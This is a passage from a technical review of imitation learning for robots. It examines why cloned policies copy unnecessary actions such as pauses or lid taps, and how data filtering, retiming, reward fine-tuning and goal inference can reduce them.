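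A larger Δ doesn't solve this. Once Δ exceeds 1, the two sets overlap, and a movement halfway between tapping and lifting satisfies every recording. Once Δ reaches 2, each set contains both movements, so always tapping and never tapping have the same loss, however many demonstrators tapped. According to the paper, a related problem is likely when people pass an obstacle on either side, since the policy will probably settle on one side.

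Counter-BC's results therefore concern errors scattered around the right action, which are closer to the chance variation behind overfitting than to a habit the demonstrators share. Some of the gain may also come from less random output, because the policies in these experiments learn how much the demonstrators' actions varied as well as their average. The experiments did not test ordinary cloning at a low temperature, which would have shown how much of the gain came from reducing randomness.

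Training with this method takes about five times as long as ordinary cloning, and a Δ much larger than the demonstrators' errors can make the policy worse than an ordinary clone. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a low Δ and suggest values from 0.2 for skilled demonstrators to 0.5 for beginners.

### Simple policies can drift

A restricted policy can fail even when its demonstrator is just as simple. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies demonstrators who always take the same action in the same situation and whose actions vary smoothly between situations. The physical system is stable, so disturbances die away unless the policy amplifies them. A learner counts as simple if its average action also varies smoothly and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every situation.

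They constructed tasks in which, for any method that produces simple policies, there is a case where the expected execution error is at least

C · min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²))

Here H is the number of steps, C is a constant, and ε is roughly the error that a good learner can achieve in the demonstrator's own situations. L limits how steeply the learner's average action can change, and M limits how abruptly it can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The bound stops growing at 1/(ML²), which is lower for policies that can change more abruptly.

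The proof relies on demonstrations that don't reveal how the system responds to mistakes. In a simplified version, an error x becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x at the next step, plus the policy's correction, and the demonstrations don't show which case applies. Subtracting 1.1x removes the error in one case and makes it 2.2 times as large in the other. Without any correction, the error grows by 10% a step in both cases, reaching 117 times its original size after 50 steps. No other fixed correction proportional to the error does better in both cases.

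A more complicated policy can avoid this problem. It can alternate between subtracting and adding 1.1x, which removes the error within two steps in either case. It can also infer from its history which case it is in, choose between the two corrections at random, or switch abruptly between them depending on the size of the error.

In experiments on one of these constructed systems, an ordinary clone drifted further as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Diffusion policies drifted less, and policies that executed several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless something systematically disturbs it. Few real tasks are like that, so the result describes a worst case.

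Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple cloning is safe if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Engineers who want to restrict a policy should therefore have demonstrators start from varied positions and recover from small errors. But if the system is stable only while the demonstrator controls it, even a very expressive policy can make errors that grow exponentially when it learns from demonstrations alone.

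These results show that restricting a policy can create unnecessary motion that wasn't in the demonstrations, and an observer might wrongly blame that motion on the demonstrators. Because the results are about drift, they don't show whether a simple policy copies more or fewer taps.

The guarantee by Foster and colleagues requires a policy to match the demonstrator's exact actions with high probability. A policy that outputs continuous movements can be extremely close to the demonstrator everywhere without ever matching exactly, so the guarantee suits discrete choices, such as whether to tap or lift, better than the exact path of the arm.

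### Generative policies and expressivity

Diffusion and flow policies, two closely related kinds of generative policy, have often outperformed regression policies. Many researchers attributed this to the generative policies' ability to represent several alternative actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for flow and regression.

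Flow and regression policies with matched architectures did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies did more than 5% better on only a few tasks, which required high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame. Architecture affected performance much more than the choice between flow and regression did.

Pan and colleagues then looked for alternative actions where they should be easiest to find, such as just before inserting the tool, when human demonstrators pause for varying lengths of time. The actions sampled from the flow policy formed a single cluster, with no separate groups for waiting and moving. Replacing each sampled action with the average of 64 samples reduced success on this task only from 80% to 76%. If the policy had been choosing between two very different movements, averaging them should have reduced success much more.

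Yet the deterministic policies reproduced the variety in their demonstrations. In a simulated kitchen, demonstrators had done the same chores in different orders. Across 1,000 runs of each policy, regression policies completed the chores in about as many orders as flow policies did. Pan and colleagues explain that two demonstrations rarely pass through exactly the same situation, so a policy can learn one action for each situation and switch between the demonstrators' choices as small details change.

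This undermines the prediction that a deterministic policy will drop a minority habit. If no two boxes look alike, a deterministic policy can tap 80% of them by reacting to shadows and scratches. Lowering the temperature of a probabilistic policy that does this would change little, because its probability of tapping any given box is already close to 0% or 100%. An engineer can check for this by computing that probability for a range of new scenes. Changing the temperature will have the effect shown in the table above if most of the values are near 80%, but not if they are near 0% or 100%.

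Pan and colleagues slightly disturbed the robot and measured how much the policy's next action changed. Regression policies were more sensitive than generative policies in all five comparisons, so generative policies were not more expressive in this sense either.

Pan and colleagues retrained on recordings from a deterministic policy to remove variation in the demonstrations. On the tool-hanging task, success rates were 78% for flow and 58% for regression with the original human recordings, and 72% and 64% with the new ones. They conclude that variety in the demonstrations cannot explain flow's whole advantage. But the gap fell from 20 points to 8, so variety may explain a good part of the advantage, although the new recordings could have been easier to learn for other reasons.

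Their own explanation is that generative policies correct their output in stages. They built a policy that makes a first guess and refines it once. In training, the refining step learns to recover the correct action from a mixture of 90% correct action and 10% noise. When the robot runs, the policy uses no randomness. On the hardest of four task sets from the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression.

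The two-step policy and the flow policy had about the same validation loss as regression, but after small disturbances their actions stayed closer to the range of actions demonstrators took in similar situations. Staying close to that range helps a robot insert a tool. It might also make a robot return to a demonstrated habit, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Model size and copying

Pan and colleagues also varied model size on two of the hardest tasks. Success rates rose with model size for every method, though regression could outperform flow among the smallest models. This is evidence against shrinking the network as a general remedy, at least for human demonstrations of precise tasks.

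*WorldToken* (2026) reports a broader experiment, with five model sizes and several amounts of data on a simulated household benchmark. Between the smallest and largest datasets, error on held-out demonstrations fell by 47% to 57%, depending on the model, and task success rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. Extra data improved larger models' predictions of the demonstrators' actions more. Each doubling of the data cut held-out error by about 10% for a small model and 14% for two larger ones. The larger models' lead in task success did not grow in the same way.

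The larger models may have learned the demonstrators' shared habits more accurately, but the extra accuracy could also come from better predicting differences in timing or position that are unrelated to unnecessary actions. The sweep measured prediction error and success, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

According to the overfitting hypothesis, expressive policies copy useless actions because they learn more of the accidents in their training sample. The evidence mainly concerns whether they learn more accidents. Counter-BC's gains with clumsy demonstrators and little data suggest that seeking a simpler policy can protect against scattered errors, but in the size sweeps, any such protection from a smaller network did not outweigh the loss of skill. Whether learning these accidents leads policies to copy useless actions remains untested, because none of these studies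 counted useless actions at different model sizes.

Researchers who have already trained models of several sizes could start to fill this gap without training more. They could measure path length and pausing time in the successful runs and compare both with the demonstrations. If both measures rose with model size and levelled off at the demonstrators' values, the larger models would probably be copying more accurately. If they rose past those values and came back down with more data, overfitting would be the better explanation.

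## Removing unnecessary actions from the demonstrations

Cloning pushes a policy towards taking an action as often as it appears in the training data, so an engineer can make the policy take an unnecessary action less often by removing examples of it. This works even on a habit that most demonstrators share, whereas a smaller or simpler model may well keep that habit. But the policy will also copy any mistakes the engineer makes while editing the data.

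### Choosing and checking an edit

Before editing out the lid tap, an engineer should use the deletion test to confirm that it is unnecessary. The engineer then needs a rule for finding taps in the recordings, such as "the finger touches the lid and moves away while the lid stays shut". The engineer can then either cut the tap out of each recording or discard every recording that contains one.

Cutting taps out of the recordings works better than discarding recordings that contain them when the rule for finding taps misses some. Suppose 80 of 100 recordings contain a tap and the rule finds 72 of them. Cutting leaves 8 taps in 100 recordings, so the policy should tap about 8% of lids. Discarding leaves only 28 recordings, 8 of which contain a tap, so the policy should tap about 29% of lids. Discarding also leaves the policy far fewer examples of lifting to learn from.

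However, cutting out an action joins frames that were not originally adjacent. If the finger ends its tap 3 centimetres from where it began, the edited recording jumps 3 centimetres in a single frame, and the policy may learn to lunge. Replaying the edited recordings on the robot shows whether they still open the box.

The engineer then retrains the same network with the same settings and counts taps. If the policy stops tapping, the taps in the recordings were a cause, because only the recordings changed. This doesn't show whether the policy had learned a general habit or memorised particular recordings, since both depend on the recorded taps. If the policy still taps far more than 8% of lids, something other than the recorded taps is contributing.

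A higher success rate after editing is weaker evidence than a lower tapping rate. Shorter recordings contain fewer decisions, so errors have less chance to build up and success can rise no matter what the engineer cuts. A good control would leave the taps in and shorten the recordings by the same amount in another way, such as by speeding up the approach to the box.

### Doing nothing in Minecraft

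In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. The policy chose key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. The null action, pressing nothing and leaving the mouse still, was the most common human action, at 35% of the total. Players did nothing while they waited for something in the game to finish, between other actions, or when they went to get a glass of water. Early versions of the policy took the null action much more often than people did, frequently in over 95% of frames.

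A small error in each frame could amplify idleness this much. Suppose human pauses last 10 frames on average, so an idle player has a 10% chance of acting in the next frame. If a policy starts pauses as often as people do but has only a 0.3% chance per frame of ending one, its pauses will last 17 seconds on average instead of half a second, and it will be idle about 95% of the time. Its estimate of the chance that an idle player stays idle for one more frame has risen only from 90% to 99.7%. Baker and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a policy that tends to repeat its last action would behave this way.

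The study compared four treatments of the training data: keeping every null action, removing all of them, removing only runs of three or more, and removing only runs of 21 or more. Filtering generally helped, and the policy crafted every tracked item at a higher rate. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters. Initial experiments had favoured removing every null action, and the team trained its largest models that way before further tuning changed the ranking. Each result came from a single training run, so the small differences between filters may be due to chance.

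A plausible reason to keep the shortest pauses is that even a twentieth of a second of doing nothing can be necessary. In Minecraft's menus, a double click gathers all items of one kind into a stack. In the recording, it appears as three frames, with the mouse button down, up, and down again. If the mouse isn't moving, the middle frame is a null action, and deleting it turns the double click into one long press. The paper doesn't give this as the reason for its result.

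Some of the policy's idleness came from how it chose keys, not from the recordings. Baker and colleagues originally had the policy decide separately whether to press each key. Suppose that in some situation half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. The policy will then press each of the four keys with a probability of 50%, so one time in 16 it will press none of them, although no player does that.

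A policy that chose each key separately still did nothing in many frames, even when it was trained on data with no null actions. A policy that chose key combinations was idle much less often, and most of its other results in the game were similar. Further filtering could not have fixed this, because the data had no null actions left to remove. The result also runs against the idea that expressive models are the ones that overimitate, since here the less expressive policy performed more unnecessary actions. Choosing keys separately may also have contributed to the early figure of 95%.

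### Waiting for a reason

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) used a more selective filter for Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The demonstrations came from programs that had learned the game through rewards. About half the recorded actions were "no-ops", in which the program did nothing, and nearly half of those occurred while its character slept. But some no-ops were useful, such as waiting beside a stone that blocked a skeleton's arrows.

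The filter removed all actions during sleep and runs of fewer than 20 no-ops, but kept longer waits while the character was awake. This reduced the share of no-ops from about 50% to 3%. The cloned policy's score, which measures how reliably it unlocks the game's 22 achievements, rose from 95.48 to 97.68. Its average return, a measure of total reward, rose from 0.938 to 0.955, an increase of about twice the standard error of the difference.

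Park and colleagues trained each version only once, so that standard error reflects variation between games, not between training runs. They also did not include a policy trained with every no-op removed. The comparison therefore suggests that filtering helped a little, but it does not show that keeping the long waits mattered.

The best Minecraft filter removed long pauses and kept the shortest ones, while the Crafter filter did almost the opposite. Each makes sense for its demonstrators. A person who stops for a long time may have left the keyboard, whereas a program trained to survive is more likely to be waiting for safety. An engineer should therefore check why a dataset's demonstrators paused before copying its threshold.

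### How an idle-frame rule can delete a necessary wait

Robot recordings rarely contain an explicit "do nothing" action, so engineers look for frames in which the robot barely moves. In *SCAP*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 demonstrations recorded on a real arm at 30 frames a second. They treated a step between frames as idle if every joint turned by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's opening changed by less than 0.0001 metres. They deleted every idle step, however short the pause, with no exception for frames around a grasp or release.

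These thresholds correspond to a joint speed of 0.003 radians (about 0.17 degrees) per second and a gripper speed of 3 millimetres per second, so a gripper closing on a soft object at 2 millimetres per second would count as idle if the arm was still.

Removing frames in which the robot is still can also remove a necessary wait. Suppose a box has a latch that releases only after a finger has held it down for half a second. The demonstrator presses the latch, holds still for 15 steps and then lifts. Each frame's label, the action the policy learns to predict, is the robot's position in the next remaining frame, so without the still frames, the label for the end of the press is the start of the lift.

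| Original frame | What the finger is doing | Label before editing | Label after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Finishing the press | Pressed position | Pressed position, now taken from frame 116 |
| 101–115 | Holding the latch down | Stay in the pressed position | Deleted |
| 116 | About to lift | First lifting position | First lifting position |

Before editing, the recording contains 16 frames with the finger in the pressed position, and the correct action in 15 of them is to stay there. After editing, only frame 116 is left, where the latch has already released and the correct action is to lift. If the release isn't visible to the camera, the policy will learn to lift as soon as it has pressed, which is half a second too early. If the release is visible, the latch will still be closed when the finger reaches it, a situation that no longer appears in the training data.

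Lin and colleagues checked that their edits preserved the number of times the gripper opened and closed, and that no edit created a large jump in position. The check for jumps should catch the slowly closing gripper, because the gripper would be noticeably more closed after the cut than before it. It would not catch the latch, because the finger is in the same place before and after the wait. They warn that these checks do not justify removing waits during contact.

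Editing also changes how much time a label covers. A policy that predicts 32 positions at 30 frames a second normally predicts the next 1.07 seconds. If those positions span the deleted wait, they cover 1.57 seconds of the original demonstration, but the robot will still try to reach them in 1.07 seconds. Most labels still give the arm's position a thirtieth of a second later, except that a label beside a cut gives its position when it next moved.

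Removing only pauses above a minimum length would protect short waits, though not necessarily this one. Protecting the frames around gripper movements would preserve a pause to secure a grasp, but the gripper doesn't move when the finger presses the latch. It would be safer to keep frames where the robot is still if it is touching something or the scene is changing, and then to replay the edited recordings to check that the latch still releases.

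A pause's position therefore matters as much as its length. This may be why Cowling's cuts at the start of each recording helped, while Chen and colleagues' cuts throughout the task often did harm. Lin and colleagues applied their rule to the training data for every policy they compared, so their results don't show whether it helped.

### Shortening slow demonstrations

If a demonstrator moves slowly but every movement is needed, the engineer has to change the timing and keep the path. The simplest way is to keep only every second or fourth frame. Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *VOLT*, tested this on a real arm that placed a cup on a plate or pushed a cup across a table. When they trained on every fourth frame, success fell sharply because the robot often missed the cup or knocked it. Training at normal speed and skipping actions when the policy ran also worked poorly, partly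 because the policy then received images that were further apart than those it had trained on.

Later methods try to speed up only the parts of a task that don't need care. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary policy on the original demonstrations and samples many actions from it at each frame. It speeds up the demonstration less where the samples are similar, on the assumption that the movement needs precision, and more where they vary widely, on the assumption that the exact movement doesn't matter. To avoid wasting data, it makes several shortened copies of each stretch, starting at different frames.

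Across 11 simulated tasks, the resulting policies were about twice as fast on average. On a task that required inserting one part into another, one type of policy took 151 steps instead of 452, and its success rate rose from 21% to 30%. Skipping every other action of the original policy reduced success to 13%.

However, consistent actions can still be unnecessary. If every demonstrator pauses at the same spot out of habit, the sampled actions there will be very similar, so DemoSpeedup will tend to treat the pause as precise work. Where some people tap the closed lid and others lift it, the samples will vary more, so DemoSpeedup may speed up the tap but will not remove it.

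VOLT instead uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to mark the parts of each demonstration video that need care. In one task, the robot carried a tower of loose blocks in a straight line. A rival method that judges difficulty by the shape of the path marked the whole movement as safe to speed up, and DemoSpeedup switched back and forth between fast and slow. VOLT marked the movement as slow because the tower might fall. Across five real tasks, its policies were about 2.13 times as fast as ordinary clones on average, and 2.57 times as fast on the best task, with similar success rates.

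On a plug-insertion task, VOLT succeeded 63% of the time and took 19.3 seconds, while the ordinary clone succeeded 53% of the time and took 46.1 seconds. When the prompt lacked written guidelines and worked examples, the model often marked the end of a delicate step too early, and VOLT's success rate fell to 32%.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, learn the right pace from people who move faster. Operators who steer a robot remotely are usually slower than people who do similar tasks with a gripper held in the hand. The researchers trained a model on both kinds of recording to predict how fast a person with a handheld gripper would move along a given path. They then gave each remote-controlled demonstration a new clock:

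t(s) = ∫₀ˢ ds′ / v(s′)

Here s is the distance travelled along the path, and v is the predicted speed at each point. The distance includes rotation and gripper movement as well as changes in position. Suppose an arm moves 40 centimetres in 4 seconds, pauses for 2 seconds, and moves another 10 centimetres in 2 seconds. If the model predicts 20 centimetres per second for the first movement and 10 for the second, the new recording lasts 3 seconds instead of 8. The pause adds no distance, so it takes no time in the new recording.

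This could also damage a latch demonstration. The model learns speeds from the time the faster people took to cover each 2 centimetres of path, including pauses. If they also waited for the latch, the model will predict slow movement around that point. The robot would then press and lift slowly, and might not hold the latch down for the full half second.

On a real cup-stacking task, a policy trained on the original timing took 6.02 seconds. The retimed policy took 4.40 seconds at its normal pace and 3.50 at a faster setting. The original policy and the faster setting each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. In a separate analysis, Moon and colleagues' method sped up movements near grasps and releases by a factor of 1.57, compared with 1.28 for movements between them. Much of the operators' unnecessary slowness was therefore near grasps and releases, where DemoSpeedup and VOLT tend to limit speedup.

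All of these methods preserve the path, or at least most of the points along it, so the robot would still tap the lid but might do it faster.

### Selecting demonstrations

Instead of editing slow demonstrations, an engineer might train only on the fast ones. Moon and colleagues trained a policy on the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 robot episodes, whose pace was 1.5 times that of the full set. The policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the episodes, so it gained about a seventh of the extra speed, and it did not succeed more often.

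One possible reason is that an episode can be fast because its task involves long, easy movements rather than because its operator is quick. Selecting such episodes doesn't change how fast people move in any particular situation, which is what cloning copies. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the explanation can't account for the results on cup stacking, where every episode showed the same task. There, a policy trained on the shortest quarter of the episodes succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials, and its successful runs took longer than those of the policy trained on all the episodes. It may have been less reliable because it was trained on only 98 episodes instead of 412.

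Engineers can also select demonstrations by what happens in them. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) had a simulated robot rearrange objects in a home and used the simulator to log events such as grasps, drops and collisions. They could then keep only the demonstrations in which, for example, the robot picked up an object without dropping it and its collisions totalled less than 5,000 newtons of force. They report that this selection biased the cloned policies towards the selected behaviour.

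A policy trained only on demonstrations without drops is biased against dropping things, but it may still drop them when its own errors leave it with a loose grip.

*CrafterDojo* shows more clearly how much selecting demonstrations can change the frequency of an unnecessary action. Park and colleagues recorded two programs, one rewarded mainly for staying alive and unlocking achievements, and another also rewarded for collecting items, including tools. The second had a reason to keep making tools it already owned, although duplicates unlock no achievements in the game. They trained separate policies on similar amounts of data from each program and from an even mixture of the two, then counted the duplicate tools each policy made.

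The policy cloned from the survival program made 7.6 repeat tools per game, and the one cloned from the collecting program made 39.5. The policy trained on the mixture made 20.0, a little below the midpoint of 23.6. This is roughly what we would expect if cloned policies copy an unnecessary action in proportion to its share of the data. But the games differed in length, and the experiment did not compare the policies' counts with those of the programs they copied, so it can't show whether any policy exaggerated the behavior it copied. Park and colleagues chose the mixture for their main policy to keep some of the collecting program's tendency to make things.

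## Adding a goal-directed objective

Engineers can edit unnecessary taps out of the demonstrations only if they notice them. A goal-directed objective instead scores results, such as whether the box opened or how long it took, so a useless action can lower the score even if nobody has noticed it. Engineers usually add this objective after cloning, because a robot that starts with random movements would hardly ever open the box and so would have almost no successes to learn from.

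### Trading reward against resemblance

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. A policy that pursues reward alone can drift far from anything the demonstrators did, so engineers often subtract a penalty for leaving the cloned policy. Let p be the cloned policy's probability of tapping the lid, q the new policy's probability, and c the cost of a tap. For this one decision, training maximises

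J(q) = −cq − β [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the cloned one, and β sets how much it counts. The best q is where the slope of J is zero, which gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) − c/β

The cost therefore subtracts c/β from the log-odds of tapping. With any number of actions, the same calculation gives each action a a probability proportional to

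p(a) exp(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the action's reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, give the version for longer tasks. It replaces the reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the expected outcome is after that action than it is on average from the same situation.

Suppose the clone taps 80% of lids and each tap carries a penalty of 1. At β = 1, tapping has weight 0.8 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.294 and lifting has weight 0.2, so the new policy taps 60% of lids. At β = 0.25, the weight of tapping falls to 0.015 and the policy taps 7% of lids.

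| Cloned policy taps | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 0.5% | Below 0.01% |
| 80% | 60% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 97% | 64% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the more common action even more likely, whereas a penalty lowers the log-odds of tapping by the same amount regardless of how common tapping is.

The bottom row stays at 100% because the penalty is infinite for any action the clone never takes. A real network rarely gives an action exactly zero probability, but a policy that skips the tap once in 10,000 runs provides almost no examples of what happens without it. A few recordings of people lifting the lid straight away would make the reward much more effective.

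### Which rewards penalise a tap

If the reward depends only on whether the box opens, tapping and lifting get the same reward. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both and cancels out, so the best policy still taps 80% of lids at any value of β. Training on success can make the robot much better at opening boxes without making it tap any less.

Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. A slow success therefore earns less than a fast one, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose lifting the lid at once earns a reward of 1, tapping first delays that reward by one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Tapping first then earns 0.99, and at β = 0.1 the tapping rate falls only from 80% to 78%.

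The length of a step matters too. If the robot makes 30 decisions a second and a tap takes half a second, the delay is 15 steps and the tapping rate falls to 50%. But if the lift then takes another 100 steps, discounting over those steps shrinks the reward, so the delay matters less and the rate falls only to 71%. An explicit penalty of 0.01 per step would lower the rate to 47% in both cases, because its effect doesn't depend on how long the lift takes.

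These figures assume that training finds the best policy, which is difficult when the penalty for each action is small. Suppose the box opens in 80% of runs, with or without a tap, and each tap lowers the score by 0.01. A method that uses only the total score of each run would need about 25,000 runs with a tap and 25,000 without to detect the difference reliably. With a penalty of 0.1, it would need about 250 of each. A larger penalty is easier to learn from, but it also discourages slow actions that serve a purpose the reward leaves out.

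### Reinforcement learning after cloning

The most direct method is reward fine-tuning. The engineer lets the cloned policy attempt the task, scores each attempt, and trains the policy to favour actions that led to better scores than expected. This requires a way to score attempts and enough robot time to make them.

*SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reward to change only how fast a cloned policy runs. The cloned policy predicts a sequence of joint positions. Every ten steps, a second network takes the camera images and joint positions as input and picks a speed multiplier from a fixed list. The robot then moves through the predicted positions at that speed. Only the second network learns from reward, which combines a bonus for speed at every step with a reward for success.

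On three simulated tasks and three real ones, the robot worked more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy. It poured almonds into a container in 200 steps instead of 500, moving quickly to open the lid and slowing down to pour. At comparable speeds, the learned multiplier gave higher success rates than one fixed multiplier for the whole task. Success on the real tasks was slightly lower than with the original policy, though each real-robot result came from only 20 runs. The drop may be because Yuan and colleagues stopped training early to save robot time.

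They also tried making the speed bonus the same at every speed, which left discounting as the only incentive to move faster, and training became unstable. That fits the calculation above, in which discounting provided only a weak incentive to skip a tap, although this experiment was about speed, not the choice of actions.

SpeedTuning would shorten a half-second tap to about a fifth of a second but would not remove it, because the cloned policy still chooses where the arm goes. SpeedTuning's reward would also be wrong for a policy that could choose its own path. In the main experiments, the bonus at each step was proportional to the square of the speed. Suppose a run ends when the box opens. A path 50 units long at speed 2 takes 25 steps and earns 4 points a step, or 100 in total. A tap that adds 10 units to the path adds 5 steps and 20 points. A penalty on time or distance is therefore a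 better way to get the policy to drop useless movements, because a bonus for speed can increase the total reward for a detour.

### Learning from recorded outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning avoids some of the trial and error by using existing recordings. It needs a reward for each recording, which it uses to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. If tapping has a reward of −1, lifting has a reward of 0, and people tap 80% of the time, the average reward at the closed box is −0.8. The advantage is then −0.2 for tapping and 0.8 for lifting.

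A simple approach is to clone the recordings again with each action weighted by exp(advantage/β). At β = 0.25, 80 recorded taps have about the same total weight as 1.5 recorded lifts, so a policy trained on 80 taps and 20 lifts taps 7% of the time, as before. This resembles discarding the recordings with taps, except that the policy can still learn from the other actions in those recordings. But if every recording contains a tap, the data provide no evidence about what happens without one.

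Return conditioning gives the policy the eventual outcome of each recording as an extra input during training, without estimating advantages. When the robot runs, the engineer sets that input to a good outcome. If the outcome is only "success" and tapping doesn't affect success, the policy will still tap 80% of lids.

Including time in the outcome helps less than one might expect. Suppose recordings last 10 seconds on average without a tap and 10.5 seconds with one, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds in both cases. If the engineer asks for a run that takes less than 7 seconds, the policy will imitate the recordings that took less than 7 seconds. About 75% of those contain a tap, because most of them were fast for other reasons, such as a box that happened to be close to the arm. Imitating the winners caused a similar problem in the card game described by Douglas and colleagues.

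Amin and colleagues instead condition the policy on advantage, so that it learns which actions were better than usual for the situation. They train a network to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If the predicted number falls faster than expected after an action, they label the action an improvement. They train the policy on all the data, good and bad, with this label as an input, and then run the robot with the label set to "improvement".

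Because the network predicts the number of remaining steps, this method does penalise a harmless tap. If tapping takes 15 steps and 80% of people do it, tapping is 3 steps slower than average and lifting straight away is 12 steps faster. With perfect estimates, every lift and no tap would get the label, so the policy would stop tapping. But if the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 steps, 42% of taps and 79% of lifts get the label, and the policy still taps 68% of lids. The method includes an exponent that can strengthen the label's effect, and setting it to 2 would reduce the rate to 53%.

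The team first trained a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They then repeatedly let it attempt a task, recorded whether it succeeded, sometimes had people take over to correct mistakes, and retrained it on all of this data. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso, which one robot did for 13 hours straight. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per unit of time and roughly halved the failure rate.

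Throughput can rise because a policy fails less often, works faster, or both. If every attempt takes the same time, halving the failure rate can double throughput only for a policy that used to fail at least two-thirds of the time. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from faster work. The policy might have made fewer pauses and detours, or the same movements at a higher speed. Either would raise throughput, so the gain is indirect evidence that reward reduces overimitation.

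### Inferring the demonstrator's goal

All of these methods need someone to specify a reward. Another approach is to infer the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrations and let the robot plan its own way to reach it, so the robot has no recorded path to repeat.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) does this with one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes short programs, each expressing a guess about the person's intent, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size. For each guess, a planner works out several ways someone with that intent could have acted, then scores the guess by how sensible the demonstration looks in comparison. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its guesses, and after several rounds the robot applies the best one to a new scene.

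The scoring assumes that people usually, but not always, choose efficient plans. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−βF), where F is low if there are many efficient ways to carry it out. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose efficient plans, so a higher value means fewer wasteful ones.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks. From a single demonstration, it inferred the right intent on three of the four. In new scenes, its plans fulfilled the person's intent 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, they did so only 10% of the time after three demonstrations. These percentages are for plans tested in a computer reconstruction of each scene. On the physical robot, missed and dropped grasps caused further failures. In a simpler two-dimensional test with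 25 tasks about moving objects, the success rate after three demonstrations was 59% with the planner's scores and 22% without them.

Goal inference can still preserve a useless habit by treating it as part of the goal. Zandonati and colleagues treat a detour as evidence of an intended subgoal if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better. Suppose a robot compares two possible goals: opening the box, or tapping the lid and then opening it. It starts with a 1% probability for the second goal and assumes that someone who only wants the box open would tap the lid 5% of the time. After one demonstration with a tap, the probability of the second goal rises to 17%. After two it is 80%, and after three it is 99%. The more pointless the tap looks, the faster this probability rises, because a sensible person would be less likely to do it by accident.

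The method rejects any goal that a demonstration fails to satisfy, so a single recording of someone lifting the lid straight away would rule out the goal of always tapping first. If people tap 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three recordings all contain a tap, but only an 11% chance that all ten do in a set of ten.

The published system would probably leave out the tap, but only because it cannot represent it. It describes scenes using relations such as "on", "in" and "holding", and its planner can only pick up, move and place objects. A tap that moves nothing changes none of these relations, so the system would ignore it even if the demonstrator considered it essential. However, the system would record someone putting a mug on a tray before moving the mug to the table, and it might make the tray part of the goal.

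| Method | What it needs | Does it penalise a harmless tap? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning | A way to score attempts, and many attempts by the robot | Yes, if the score includes time, effort or the tap itself |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Recordings with rewards, including some without the tap | Yes, if the reward includes such a cost and the estimates are accurate enough to detect it |
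| Return conditioning | Recordings labelled with their outcomes | Often only weakly, even if the outcome includes time |
| Goal inference | A planner, a description of the scene and a range of possible goals | Yes, if its plans minimise effort and it doesn't infer that the tap was intended |

### Reaching the same goal with different objects

An imitation policy might in principle learn to infer goals without an explicit planner. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested this by showing robots a video of a person doing a task, then placing them in scenes that matched the video to varying degrees. In one example, the person makes tea with a tea bag. At the easiest level, the robot has the same tea bag in the same place. At the second level, the tea bag is somewhere else, and at the third, the robot has loose tea leaves instead. At the hardest level, it has only matcha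 powder, which it must mix rather than steep.

The team trained nine kinds of model on a dataset with more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot episodes. They report that performance held up until the robot had to achieve the same purpose with a different kind of object. Detailed real-robot results cover four of the models, which were given ten additional demonstrations of each test task. Their average success rates at the four levels were 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%. The model that did best at the first three levels fell from 56% at the third to 29% at the fourth, while another stayed at 33%. Without robot demonstrations of the test tasks, the best success rate in simulation was 13%.

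This suggests that the models learned how to handle particular kinds of object more than the purpose of handling them that way. However, mixing powder may be a harder movement than dipping a tea bag, so part of the drop could come from a lack of skill. The test would separate these two explanations better if the researchers also told the robot the goal directly and measured how much of the drop remained.

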